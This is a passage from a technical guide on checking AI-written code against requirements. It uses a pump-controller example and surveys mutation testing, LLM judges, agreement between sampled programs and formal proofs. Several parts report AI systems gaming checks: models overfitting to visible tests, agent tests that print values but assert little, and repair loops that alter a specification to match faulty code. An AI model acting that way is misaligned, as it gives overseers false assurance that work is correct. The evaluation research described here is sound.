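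The percentages don't carry over to normal pipelines. A normal pipeline runs the whole test suite, so it would already stop the 7.8% that Wang and colleagues caught that way. But many pipelines also let the model see the tests and try again, which SWE-bench does not, and the model may then overfit to them. The patches are also from 2025 or earlier, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every frontier model it tested had seen some of the tasks or solutions in training.

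The biggest practical difference is that all four studies had a reference patch, while a pipeline has only a requirement and a model's output, with no correct answer written.

### Writing tests from the requirement

Whoever writes the tests should therefore work from the requirement, without looking at the output first. (Tests that a model writes for its own code are a separate matter.) The instructions in *TestSuiteBench* (2026), a benchmark for test-writing agents, state the aim well: the suite must reject every mutant that violates the specification and pass any implementation that follows it.

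The list of clauses used for tracing is a good starting point for writing tests. Each clause of the pump's requirement needs at least one test at the exact level it names. "Keep it stopped until an operator resets it" needs one test that the pump stays off while nobody presses reset, and another that it starts again after an operator does. Without the second test, a program that never restarts the pump after a trip would pass.

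Some faults appear only after an earlier event has changed the program's state. Three of the 66 rejected patches that Li and colleagues inspected were of this kind. One of them, for deleting database records, worked on a fresh query but failed if the program had already used the query. Fault 4 is similar, since the function handles a level of 15% correctly unless the tank has tripped. Better-chosen inputs exposed 36 of the other faulty patches, and checking the final result of several connected functions exposed the remaining 27.

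The next step is to measure coverage of the changed lines, which for a new file means all of them. An unexecuted line can mean that a test is missing. If the tests already cover every clause, the model may have added something nobody asked for, such as a branch that delays filling at night. On the 211 tasks where STING added tests, the original suites ran an average of only 40.8% of the lines in and around the fix, and the new tests raised this to 51.6%.

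### Measuring the suite with mutants

Mutants then show whether the tests would notice a mistake. Suppose the model has corrected fault 4, and `step` now accepts a reset:

```python
def step(self, level, reset=False):
    if reset:
        self.tripped = False
    if level >= self.spec["trip_level"]:
        self.tripped = True
    if self.tripped or level >= self.spec["stop_level"]:
        self.running = False
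    elif level <= self.spec["start_level"]:
        self.running = True
    return self.running
```

A tool or a model makes nine altered copies of the code, called mutants, and the pipeline runs the suite on each. The suite "kills" a mutant if any test fails on it. The small suite below has the four tests at 10%, 50%, 85% and 92%. The larger one adds tests at exactly 20% and exactly 80%, the test that checks that the trip holds, and a test of the reset.

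| Mutant | Small suite | Larger suite |
|---|---|---|
| Never starts the pump | Killed | Killed |
| Ignores the 80% stop | Killed | Killed |
| Switches off between 20% and 80% | Killed | Killed |
| Starts only below 20% | Survives | Killed |
| Stops only above 80% | Survives | Killed |
| Forgets the trip | Survives | Killed |
| Ignores the reset | Survives | Killed |
| Trips only above 90% | Survives | Survives |
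| Checks twice that the pump hasn't tripped | Equivalent | Equivalent |

The last mutant behaves exactly like the original, so no test could kill it and it doesn't count. The mutation score is the share of the others that the suite kills:

mutation score = killed / (all mutants − equivalent mutants)

The small suite scores 3 / (9 − 1) = 37.5%, even though its four levels look like sensible choices. The larger suite scores 7 / 8 = 87.5%. One mutant survives because the trip test peaks at 92% and doesn't check whether the trip works at exactly 90%. Replacing 92 with 90 brings the score to 100%.

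A score of 100% means only that the suite catches these eight mistakes, so the choice of mutants matters. In STING, mechanical edits produced surviving mutants in 50 of the 500 tasks, while mutants written by GPT-5-mini survived in 380. Over half of the surviving mutants of each type changed a condition. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) tells the model which weakness in a test to exploit, such as reliance on one input value or on an exception as the only sign of the bug.

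*LoLBench* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks on large software systems, used 1,688 mutants to look for requirements that its tests had missed. The original tests killed 61.08% of the mutants, and adding new tests raised that to 95.97%. The second figure is probably higher than it would be on fresh mutants, because the same mutants were used to decide where new tests were needed.

A simpler way to judge a test is to check that it fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code. This check is worth doing but proves little. Wu and colleagues cite a benchmark called SWEPatchTest, where the best setup passed it on 59.29% of tasks but accepted every sampled correct patch and rejected every sampled wrong one on only 9.21%.

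Without a reference solution, a pipeline has to mutate the model's own output, which may be wrong. Mutants of the original pump function can't "forget the trip", because that function never recorded it. But surviving mutants can still reveal faults. Suppose a mutant deletes the emergency stop from the original function. No test can kill it, because the normal stop already switches the pump off at every level above 80%. A tool might dismiss this mutant as equivalent, but an engineer who looks at it will see that the emergency stop does nothing, which is fault 4.

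It also helps to build mutants from the requirement by asking a model to write, for each clause, a version of the program that breaks it. These mutants cover clauses the original output ignored. SWE-ABS took 18.5 minutes and $2.50 per task, which is reasonable for a test suite that checks many outputs but expensive for one that a pipeline uses once.

### Random inputs and known relations

All these tests use inputs that someone chose. A property-based test generates inputs at random and checks a general rule on each. The rule for the trip is that if nobody presses reset, the pump never runs after a reading of 90% or more. In Python, with the Hypothesis library, it looks like this:

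```python
@given(lists(integers(0, 100)))
def test_never_runs_after_trip(levels):
    pump = new_pump()
    tripped = False
    for level in levels:
        running = pump.step(level)
        tripped = tripped or level >= 90
        assert not (tripped and running)
```

The original function breaks the rule whenever a reading of 90 or more comes before one of 20 or less. If every reading from 0 to 100 were equally likely, about 44% of lists of ten readings would do that, so a hundred lists would almost certainly expose the fault, even if nobody had thought to test a draining tank. Hypothesis then looks for a simpler input that still fails, such as `[90, 0]`.

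Someone still has to think of the rule. "The pump never runs after a trip" comes from the requirement, which doesn't cover failed sensors, so random readings won't expose fault 5. A rule can also be too weak. A pump that never runs would satisfy this one, so the suite still needs a test that the pump starts.

Metamorphic tests are useful when nobody knows the right output for an input but someone knows how two outputs should relate. For example, adding 5 to every reading in any sequence and to all three levels in the specification should not change when the pump switches on and off. A program that hard-codes 90 instead of reading `trip_level` breaks this relation once the trip level becomes 95. The test would miss fault 4, though, because the faulty function restarts at the same moment in both runs.

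Such relations may be the best tests available for engineering simulations, where the right answer is often unknown. If an engineer mirrors the geometry and heating of a part, the calculated temperatures should be mirrored too. In a related approach, UTBoost keeps the input the same and changes the program, on the assumption that two correct patches should give the same test results.

### When tests ask for too much

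Every test the pipeline adds can also reject correct work, and the risk grows with the size of the suite. If each of 200 tests independently has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, there is a 63% chance (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰) that at least one is wrong and could block a correct program.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and reported that 59.4% had serious flaws in the tests or the description. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required specific implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. One task was to make Pylint, a code-checking tool, use Python's type hints in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used any other name failed before any test ran. Because the audit covered only tasks that o3 had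 trouble with, 59.4% overstates the problem for the benchmark as a whole, but the flawed tasks it found still make up about 16% of the full 500.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. Some tasks have tests that are too strict, and others have tests so thin that incomplete fixes pass. One suite can have both problems, so a high rejection rate doesn't show that a suite is thorough.

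The pump's reset test could easily become too strict. In the test, the operator presses reset after a trip, with the tank at 15%. The corrected program restarts the pump in the same call. Another program might clear the trip in one call and restart the pump in the next, a fraction of a second later. The requirement allows both, but a test that checks only the first result rejects the second program. The test should give the pump a few calls to start. It should also not read the variable `tripped`, because another correct program might store the trip under a different name.

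STING's filter works here too. A pipeline can rename the variables in a program that passes, or reorder independent lines, and rerun the suite. Any test that now fails checks how the program is written rather than what it does. This won't catch a test that requires behaviour nobody asked for, such as the 42-character limit, because the rewritten program still has that behaviour. To catch those tests, each test can include a reference to the clause it enforces, and a person can review any test without one.

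## Using models as checkers: generated tests, judges and agreement between answers

A tester who writes a test for every clause has to supply each expected result, and many teams now have a language model do this, so its answer serves as the oracle. A pipeline can also have a model read the program and judge whether it is correct, or request several programs and compare their behavior. None of these methods needs a reference solution, but all of them can miss an error in the program if the checker makes the same error.

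### Tests written from the code

Suppose a pipeline shows a model the original pump function, which doesn't hold the trip, and asks for tests. The model might return this one:

```python
def test_restarts_when_level_is_low():
    assert play([10, 50, 92, 60, 20]) == True
```

The function restarts the pump at 20%, so the test passes and fault 4 stays in the program. When someone later corrects the function, the pump stays off at 20%, the test fails, and the gate blocks the correct version.

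*Why AI Unit Tests Pass But Code Is Broken* (Zilberfeld, 2026) describes code that treated a credit card as expired from the second day of the month printed on it, although cards stay valid until the end of that month. A model then wrote a test asserting that a card marked September 2026 had expired by 16 September.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how seeing the code first affects the tests a model writes. They collected faulty programs that five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, had written for three sets of Python tasks. For each task they kept the program whose fault was hardest to detect, and had the models write tests. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference solution. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the request for them followed the faulty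 program in the same conversation, and 25% when the model started afresh with only the task description.

Tests written from both the code and the description detected only 1.9 percentage points more faults than tests written from the code alone, so the models seem to have relied on the code once they had it. Asking them to reason first, summarise the code or check their own tests didn't close the gap with tests written from the description alone. Even deliberately vague descriptions without the code led to better tests than the full description with it.

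The difference probably comes from the expected outputs. Tests written in the same conversation and tests written from the description alone both ran between 95% and 99% of the lines on average. In many cases the description-only tests triggered the faulty behaviour less often than the same-conversation tests, but when they did trigger it, they were more likely to expect the correct output.

A pipeline should therefore request tests in a separate session that contains the requirement and no code. This helps, but three quarters of the faults still went undetected in the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, although they had kept the hard ones and used mostly small models. Tests from a separate session can also reject correct programs, as Sion and April found when they used a fresh instance to write tests.

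### How many wrong programs do these tests reject?

*OmniCode* (Sonwane, Tu and colleagues, 2026) requires model-written tests to pass on the developers' fix for a real issue and fail on each of a small set of plausible but wrong patches, most of them failed attempts by weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 68.9% of the Python bugs in the benchmark but wrote tests that met this standard for only 14.6% of the Python test-writing tasks.

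The best result in any language was 25.0%, by DeepSeek-V3.1 on C++. Its score would have been 43.8% if the tests had only needed to pass on the correct fix. More than half of its attempts failed even on the correct fix, and over 40% of the rest accepted at least one wrong patch. Some models used up their $2 budget for an attempt before finishing, so these scores partly reflect unfinished work.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Mutation*, measured the two abilities separately. Seven models wrote test suites for the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A suite was valid if it failed on the original bug and passed on the developers' fix. The researchers also ran each suite on several mutants of the fix and counted how many it rejected. These are some of the results with Claude Code, the better of the two agent frameworks they tried:

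| Model | Valid suites | Mutants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.4% | 71.7% |
| Kimi-K2 | 19.2% | 45.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 20.4% | 39.1% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.2% | 28.7% |

The right-hand column overstates the quality of the suites. Sun and colleagues give a suite credit for rejecting a mutant even if it also rejects the correct fix, so a suite that rejected everything would score 100%. Each task had three to five mutants, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 had too few valid suites to account for all the mutants its suites rejected. Some must have been rejected by suites that also rejected the correct fix or missed the original bug.

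In another respect, the test in this column is hard, because the researchers chose mutants that several model-written suites had missed. With the simpler of the two frameworks, the models rejected an average of 39.8% of these mutants, compared with 71.0% of mutants made by mechanical edits. A team that measures its generated tests only on mechanical mutants will probably overrate the tests.

These models date from 2025. Newer ones should do better, but *SpecGuardBench* suggests that the problem remains, because even agents running much newer models often failed to build faithful checks. Better instructions can also help. In *REAgent* (2026), a method that works from explicit requirements raised the share of correct tests from 13% to between 23% and 46%, depending on the setup.

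### The tests that agents write for themselves

Coding agents often write tests while they work. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, examined whether these tests help agents resolve issues. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new tests in 83% of tasks and resolved 74.4% of all tasks, while GPT-5.2 wrote new tests in 0.6% and resolved 71.8%.

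Models can differ for many reasons, so the researchers also changed the instructions for four models. When encouraged to write tests, GPT-5.2 did so in 322 tasks where it previously hadn't, but it still resolved 359 of 500, gaining 27 tasks and losing 27 others. Gemini 3 Pro, given the same encouragement, went from 371 to 366. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2, which normally wrote many tests, were discouraged from writing them. Kimi dropped from 317 resolved tasks to 304 and DeepSeek from 300 to 291, while their input tokens fell by 49% and 33%.

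None of the four changes was statistically significant. Both models that wrote fewer tests did slightly worse, so the tests may have had a benefit too small to detect with 500 tasks.

The content of the tests helps to explain the result. In the tasks it resolved and wrote tests for, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 25 print statements and only 5 assertions. Printing a value helps an agent debug by showing what the program does, but a print statement doesn't fail when the value is wrong. A gate that counts these files as passing tests is mostly checking that the programs ran without crashing.

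### Asking a model for a verdict

A model can also act as a judge by reading the requirement and the code and assessing whether the code satisfies the requirement. This takes a single call and works when nobody has written any tests. A good judge could find fault 4 by noticing that the function doesn't store the trip.

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested five judges, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on more than 700 Python tasks. Every task came with a correct program and a buggy one, so the researchers could count false rejections and false acceptances separately. The judges made both kinds of error and frequently rejected correct code.

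Prompts that asked for more explanation led to more wrong verdicts. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for a reason, and the longest asked for a reason and a corrected program. A judge that has to explain what is wrong with a program may report a fault even when the program is correct, much as a model may invent a value to fill a required field.

Judges sometimes reject correct code because they can't see everything it relies on. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined the wrong verdicts of eight judges by hand. In 19% of the false rejections, the judge had misunderstood a statement in the code. In others, it objected to functions that were missing from the excerpt but belonged to Java's standard library, or marked the code down for qualities other than correctness. A judge of pump code that doesn't know the controller's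 function library could also object to functions missing from the excerpt, so the prompt should include a list of the library's functions.

Other judges are too lenient. In *SLMJury* (2026), 60 to 65% of the errors by the three best small judges were false acceptances. Those judges graded mathematics and general reasoning rather than code, and the share depends on how many wrong answers they received. Still, a team can't assume that a judge is strict. It can measure both error rates by giving the judge programs known to be correct and mutants known to be wrong.

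A judge can be almost useless even when most of its verdicts are right. In Fox and colleagues' study of medical notes, the best ordinary judge flagged notes with an omission barely more often than intact ones. If one note in ten had an omission, using that judge as a gate would lower the escape rate only from 10% to 9.9%. The researchers' better method, which checked the note against a list of facts, would lower it to 6.9%.

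### When the judge would have made the same mistake

Using the same model as writer and judge adds another bias. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own output to better human work. All eight code judges mentioned above also underrated human-written code by a large margin. A pipeline that asks a model to choose between its own pump program and an engineer's may therefore reject the engineer's even when it is better.

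The judges' preferences may explain part of this, but shared errors could produce the same result. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the answer key for grading other models. If the judge and the other model chose the same wrong option, the judge marked it correct. Each judge therefore overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

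*Coding Triangle* (2025) found a similar pattern with test cases, which pair an input with an expected output. The model QwQ-32B correctly accepted up to 90% of the official test cases. When models judged test cases they had written themselves, most of their errors were accepting wrong ones.

Using a judge model from another company removes any preference a model has for its own style. It is less effective against shared errors, because models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes.

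### Giving the judge something to go on

A judge that only reads code has to work out what the code does before it can compare that with the requirement. Running the program does the first part reliably. For the pump, the pipeline could give the judge this record from the simulator:

| Level | 10 | 50 | 92 | 60 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump | on | on | off | off | on |

The judge now only has to compare the last column with the sentence about the operator's reset. Execution results should help most in cases like this, where the requirement is clear but the program's behaviour is hard to work out from the code. They help much less when the requirement doesn't cover the situation, as with failed sensors.

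The test results given to the judge also have to come from tests that weren't derived from the code. If a model wrote 40 tests based on a faulty function, a report that all 40 passed falsely reassures the judge. Raw inputs and outputs are safer evidence than a count of passes, because the judge can compare them directly with the requirement.

A pipeline can also test the judge's objections by running code. Jin and Chen propose making a judge supply a corrected version of any program it rejects. A filter then runs both versions on the available tests and on extra ones that respect the specification. Suppose a judge objects that the pump function doesn't hold the trip and returns a version that does. The two versions behave differently after a reading of 92%, and the judge's version is the one that meets the requirement. If another judge objects to a variable's name and returns a renamed version,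 the two behave identically, so the pipeline can ignore the objection.

Jin and Chen's filter uses the benchmark's own tests, which contain the right answers. A pipeline usually has no such tests, so it may find that two versions differ without knowing which is right. It can still pass the input on which they differ to a person or another check, to determine the correct output for that specific case.

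### Comparing several programs

Comparing programs' outputs can also reveal errors without a judge. If an input has only one correct output and two programs give different outputs for it, at least one of the programs is wrong. Valentin and colleagues build on this with a measure called incoherence, the probability that two programs sampled for the same task give different outputs on the same input.

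Let I be the incoherence, and let E be the error, the probability that a sampled program is wrong on a typical input. Take two sampled programs, A and B. Whenever their outputs differ, A is wrong, or B is wrong, or both are. The probability of a difference therefore can't exceed the probability that A is wrong plus the probability that B is wrong. Each of these is E, so

I ≤ 2E, and therefore E ≥ I / 2

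If two sets of outputs differ 12% of the time, their average error rate is at least 6%, and calculating this doesn't require knowing the right output.

The actual error can be much higher. Suppose 70% of the pump programs a model writes fail to hold the trip and the other 30% hold it correctly. Two of its programs will then differ on this 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The difference shows only if a reading of 90 or more comes before one of 20 or less, which happens in about 44% of random lists of ten readings. The incoherence is therefore about 18% (0.42 × 0.44), so the error must be at least half that, or 9%. The actual error is about 31% (0.7 × 0.44). A majority vote would make matters worse here by choosing the version that fails to hold the trip.

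Valentin and colleagues tested the method with 16 models on two sets of short Python tasks, MBPP and HumanEval. Each model wrote ten programs per task, and the researchers ran them on 1,000 generated inputs.

| | MBPP | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| Average incoherence | 12.0% | 5.6% |
| Lowest error this allows | 6.0% | 2.8% |
| Actual average error | 30.1% | 10.5% |
| Tasks with some error where programs disagreed | 69% | 66% |
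| Average error where programs agreed | 18.7% | 4.7% |

The method raised no false alarms, which follows from the inequality. If a model never makes an error on a task, all its programs give the right output, so they can't disagree. But this guarantee is about the model's performance on the task, and a pipeline uses one particular program. If nine of ten programs are right and one is wrong, the alarm is correct because the model does make errors on the task, but a gate that rejects all ten also rejects nine correct ones.

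The last row matters more to someone deciding whether to accept a program. On MBPP, agreement between ten programs cut the average error from 30% to 19%, a real improvement, but other checks are still needed.

Sampling more programs per task catches more errors, but with diminishing returns. With GPT-4o on MBPP, sampling two programs per task revealed 40% of the tasks with errors, ten revealed 72% and fifty revealed 81%. Raising the temperature setting from 0.2 to 1, which makes the model's choices more varied, increased detection from 54% to 81% with almost no extra computation.

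Comparing a model's answers caught a smaller share of errors when the model tended to repeat the same answer. Llama 3 8B, the weakest model on both benchmarks, gave conflicting answers on over 90% of the tasks where it made errors. For Claude 4 Opus, the figure was 48% on MBPP and 30% on HumanEval. Its error on HumanEval was 6.3%, but its incoherence was 0.7%. If newer models are more consistent still, their remaining mistakes will be harder to find this way.

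### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose a pipeline wants a 95% chance of noticing a disagreement that occurs 5% of the time. One trial consists of sampling two programs and one input and comparing the outputs. The chance that a trial shows no disagreement is 0.95, so the chance that N independent trials all show none is 0.95ᴺ. This has to be at most 0.05:

N ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4

If the programs agree in all of 59 trials, the minimum number needed, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on no more than 5% of inputs. This doesn't show that they are right on 95% of inputs, because the disagreement rate sets only a minimum for the error rate.

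Fifty-nine independent trials would require generating 118 programs, two per trial, which would take a lot of computation. Valentin and colleagues instead sample ten programs once and reuse them on many inputs. Their conclusion rests on ten samples of what the model might write, however many inputs they test.

The argument depends on each input having exactly one right output, but many requirements allow several. The pump requirement, for instance, doesn't specify in which call the pump restarts after a reset, so two correct programs can differ there and cause a false alarm. The same can happen when programs return the same items in a different order or round a number differently. The comparison therefore has to ignore differences that the requirement permits.

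Other disagreements, like those between Hall and Eiers' translations, show that the requirement is unclear. If half the programs trip at exactly 90% and the others only above 90%, the plant's owner, not a vote, should decide which is right.

### Shared errors

This method would miss fault 5, because every sampled program is likely to treat a reading of zero as an empty tank and run the pump. Even a thousand programs would agree, so their incoherence on that input would be zero although the tank would overflow.

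Agreement is strong evidence only if the programs fail independently, and engineers doubted that assumption long before language models existed. Some designers of critical systems had different teams write the same program and then took a vote among the outputs, on the theory that a mistake in one version would seldom occur in another. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran every version on a million inputs.

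The versions were good, with an average failure rate of about 0.07%. If they had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on roughly 130 of the million inputs. Instead, this happened on 1,255 inputs, and in the worst cases eight versions failed at once. The students had worked separately, so copying probably doesn't explain this. Some inputs are harder to handle correctly, and different people get the same ones wrong.

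Language models have more in common than those students did, because they learn from much of the same text. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. For another collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

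More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies. After accounting for accuracy, this rate of agreement was only 2 points higher for models from the same company than for other pairs in the smaller collection, and 7 points higher in the larger one. Using models from different companies therefore removes only a small part of this agreement.

Majority voting works less well when models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5% and at least one model was right on 98.4%. The vote included weaker models, which explains some of the gap between it and the best model, but adding them didn't cancel out the errors.

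These percentages don't carry over to code. A multiple-choice question often has one tempting wrong option, whereas a program can be wrong in countless ways, and two wrong programs may well differ on some input. The tempting mistakes still matter most, because several models are likely to share them. Multiplying the miss rates of two model-based checkers, as if they were independent, will usually underestimate their combined miss rate.

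Some pairs of models give the same wrong answers much less often than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one was wrong. Among four example pairs on a set of hard science questions, the share ranged from 2.1% to 46.5%. A team can make the same measurement on its own past tasks with known answers, and choose a checker that seldom repeats the mistakes of the model that wrote the output.

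The pipeline can also give the checker information that the writer didn't have. Suppose a model that writes tests for the pump receives the requirement and a list of common equipment failures, including a sensor that reads zero. It can write a test in which the level reading drops suddenly from 50% to 0%, but it can't find the expected result in the requirement. If it is instructed to mark that result as "not stated", the pipeline will produce a question for the plant's owner that we couldn't have found by sampling pump programs, however many we sampled.

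## Proving correctness, and checking what was proved

A test suite checks a program only on inputs that someone chose or a generator produced. In formal verification, a tool tries to prove that the program satisfies a formal specification, which is a logical statement of what the program must do, on every input.

Such proofs used to take too much work for most software. According to ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026), the team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel with a proof of correctness, spent about ten times as long on the proofs as on design and implementation. The post also reports that several language models can now prove detailed properties of a data decoder in about 20 minutes. A pipeline can therefore have a model produce a proof along with the code, but how useful the proof is depends on the statement it proves.

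### The trip rule as a contract

A function's specification usually has a precondition, which states what must hold before a call, and a postcondition, which states what the function guarantees afterwards. An invariant is a condition that holds throughout, for example before and after every pass through a loop.

The controller calls the pump function over and over, so the trip rule is an invariant: once a reading has reached 90%, the pump is off until someone presses reset. Here it is in slightly shortened form in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

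```dafny
method Step(level: int, reset: bool)
  requires 0 <= level <= 100
  requires seen90 ==> !running
  ensures  seen90 == (level >= 90 || (old(seen90) && !reset))
  ensures  seen90 ==> !running
```

The `requires` lines are preconditions and the `ensures` lines are postconditions. The arrow means "implies", and `old` refers to the value before the call. The variable `seen90` exists only for the proof and records whether a reading has reached 90 since the last reset.

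Dafny turns the contract and the code into formulas. A solver then looks for a starting state and an input that satisfy every `requires` line but break an `ensures` line. If none exist, the contract holds for every call. Each call starts in the state the previous one left, so if the rule holds when the controller starts, it then holds after any number of calls.

The solver finds a counterexample for the original function, which switches the pump on when `seen90` is true, the pump is off, and the reading is 20. Readings of 90 and then 20 lead to that state, so this is fault 4.

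The repaired function fails at first too, although it is correct. Nothing in the contract rules out a state in which the level has reached 90 but the program's own variable `tripped` is false. No real run gets there, but from that state the function would start the pump at 20%. Adding `seen90 ==> tripped` as a further precondition and postcondition excludes the state, and the proof succeeds. Much of the work in formal verification consists of finding extra invariants like this one. (For a program as small as this, a script could again check every combination instead, but a solver can also handle programs with far too many to list.)

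The proof covers every sequence of readings, including those from a dead sensor that always reads zero. With those readings, `seen90` never becomes true, so the rule holds even while the pump runs and the tank overflows. In Sion and April's notation, P satisfies S, but the assumption W that the reading equals the level is false, so the proof does not rule out fault 5. An engineer could add a separate variable for the true level and ask for a proof that it never passes 100%. The tool could then return the dead sensor as a counterexample, but only if the engineer allowed the reading to differ from the level.

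### Model checkers for controllers

Engineers write many safety interlocks as ladder diagrams, a notation that looks like a relay circuit. *ESBMC-PLC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a model checker for these diagrams. It turns the diagram into an endless loop in which each pass, or scan, reads the inputs and sets the outputs. Every input may take any value on every scan, so a proof covers all input sequences. One search looks for a violation of the property being checked within a limited number of scans, and another tries to prove by induction that the property holds for all scans.

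Their running example is a stairwell light program that ships with a commercial controller board. They first stated that the light is on only if the motion sensor or the manual switch is on. The tool refuted this, because a timer keeps the light on for 20 seconds after the last motion. A stairwell light should do that, so the mistake was in the property. The tool also warned of a real fault in the program. Pressing a button sets a variable, but the next instruction in the same scan clears it, so the buttons never turn on the light.

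On 241 benchmark programs, the tool proved 127 safe and found violations in 90, all matching the benchmark's labels. It rejected 17 because they used features it doesn't support. Its other 7 proofs relied on an arithmetic overflow, so Dantas and colleagues didn't count them as correct. The researchers wrote 217 of the programs themselves and corrected one label after an earlier run of the tool contradicted it. For both reasons, the results are weak evidence about industrial code.

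The tool's induction is also limited to properties that a single scan preserves. The pump's trip rule isn't one of them without the extra invariant, because the pump can sit at 50% in the impossible state for any number of scans and then start at 20%. In tests on properties that depend on a longer history, Dantas and colleagues found the faulty programs but could not prove any of the correct ones safe.

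An engineer could instead ask for a simpler property, that the pump is off whenever `tripped` is true. A program that never sets `tripped` would also satisfy this property, so the tool separately checks whether `tripped` can become true and labels the proof "vacuous" if it can't. A program that sets `tripped` at 95% would still pass, because the property relies on the program's own record of the trip.

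### From the verified model to the device

A proof about a controller program usually assumes that numbers have no size limit, or only the limit of a desktop computer. *ESBMC-Arduino* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) gives an example in which this assumption hides a dangerous fault. A tank sensor gives a raw reading from 0 to 1,023. The program multiplies the reading by 100 to convert it to a percentage, and raises an alarm at 80%. With 32-bit integers, a model checker proves that the alarm always sounds when the tank is that full.

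Many cheap Arduino boards use 16-bit integers, which can't exceed 32,767. At a raw reading of 898, when the tank is about 88% full, multiplying by 100 gives 89,800, which wraps around to 24,264. The program then calculates a level of 23%, and the alarm doesn't sound.

If the pump's controller converted its readings this way, the calculated level would never exceed 32%, so it would never reach the pump's stop level or trip level. The proof of the trip rule would still be valid, because it only concerns the number that `Step` receives.

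The tool needs to know the range of each input as well as the integer size. On 123 real controller programs, specifying 16-bit integers alone produced 54 false alarms and no genuine defects, because the tool tried sensor values that no hardware can deliver, such as −32,764. All 54 disappeared when Dantas and colleagues also limited each input to the range of the board's converter. Faults of this kind therefore seem to be rare, although an engineer reading the program is unlikely to notice one. Dantas and colleagues' method still leaves out sensor noise and the physical behaviour of the plant, so it wouldn't find fault 5 either.

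### When a language model writes the specification

A person who had read the requirement wrote the pump's contract. In a pipeline, a language model would probably write the contract, and it may get it wrong.

In October 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* on 1,403 human-written C programs from programming contests. Of these, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models wrote specifications from the problem description and the program, without being told whether the program was correct. The verifier Frama-C then tried to prove that each program satisfied its specification. A specification faithful to the requirement should make the proof fail for a faulty program.

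| Specifications for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful, and the proof failed | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Unfaithful, but the proof failed anyway | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Copied the fault, and the proof succeeded | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Too weak, and the proof succeeded | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Unclassified | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Invalid syntax | 176 | 413 | 390 |

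Only about a quarter of the faulty programs received a faithful specification. Specifications that missed a fault did so more often because they described what the program did than because they were incomplete. Tests that a model derives from the code have the same problem.

A specification copied from the code can be easier to prove than one based on the requirement, as one of the correct programs shows. The program counts the cells in a diamond that grows by one layer at a time, and it returns 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it wrote a specification with the same formula, and the proof succeeded immediately. When it was also given the requirement, it defined the diamond layer by layer, as the requirement does. This specification is more informative, but the proof failed because it needs an induction that the verifier can't do on its own. A pipeline that selects for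 successful proofs would keep the specification that only repeats the code.

Used as a filter, GPT-5.5's specifications would have accepted 126 of the 500 correct programs and 33 of the 903 faulty ones. The share of faulty programs would fall from 64% overall to 21% among those accepted, but three quarters of the correct programs would be rejected. HoarePrompt, an informal method in which the model follows the program's states in ordinary language and then gives a verdict, did much better on a subset of 557 programs. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 87.5% of the correct programs and 6.4% of the faulty ones.

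These figures probably understate what the models can do, because Wang and colleagues switched off reasoning in all three. They also classified the specifications by running test cases, which left 303 of GPT-5.5's unclassified. In a sample of 50 specifications by GPT-5.5, human reviewers judged 15 faithful and the automatic method only 7. On the other hand, contest problems are more precise than most industrial requirements.

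Wang and colleagues also tried a two-stage method, in which the model worked out the contract from the requirement alone before seeing the code. With GPT-5.5, this raised the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs from 235 to 256. Up to three rounds of repair, using the verifier's error messages, then lowered that number to 251, but raised the number of successful proofs for correct programs from 110 to 166. When a program is faulty, the easiest way to remove an error may be to change the specification to match the program. However, the drop is only five programs, and the two weaker models improved with repair on both faulty and correct programs.

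### Examples the specification must accept and refuse

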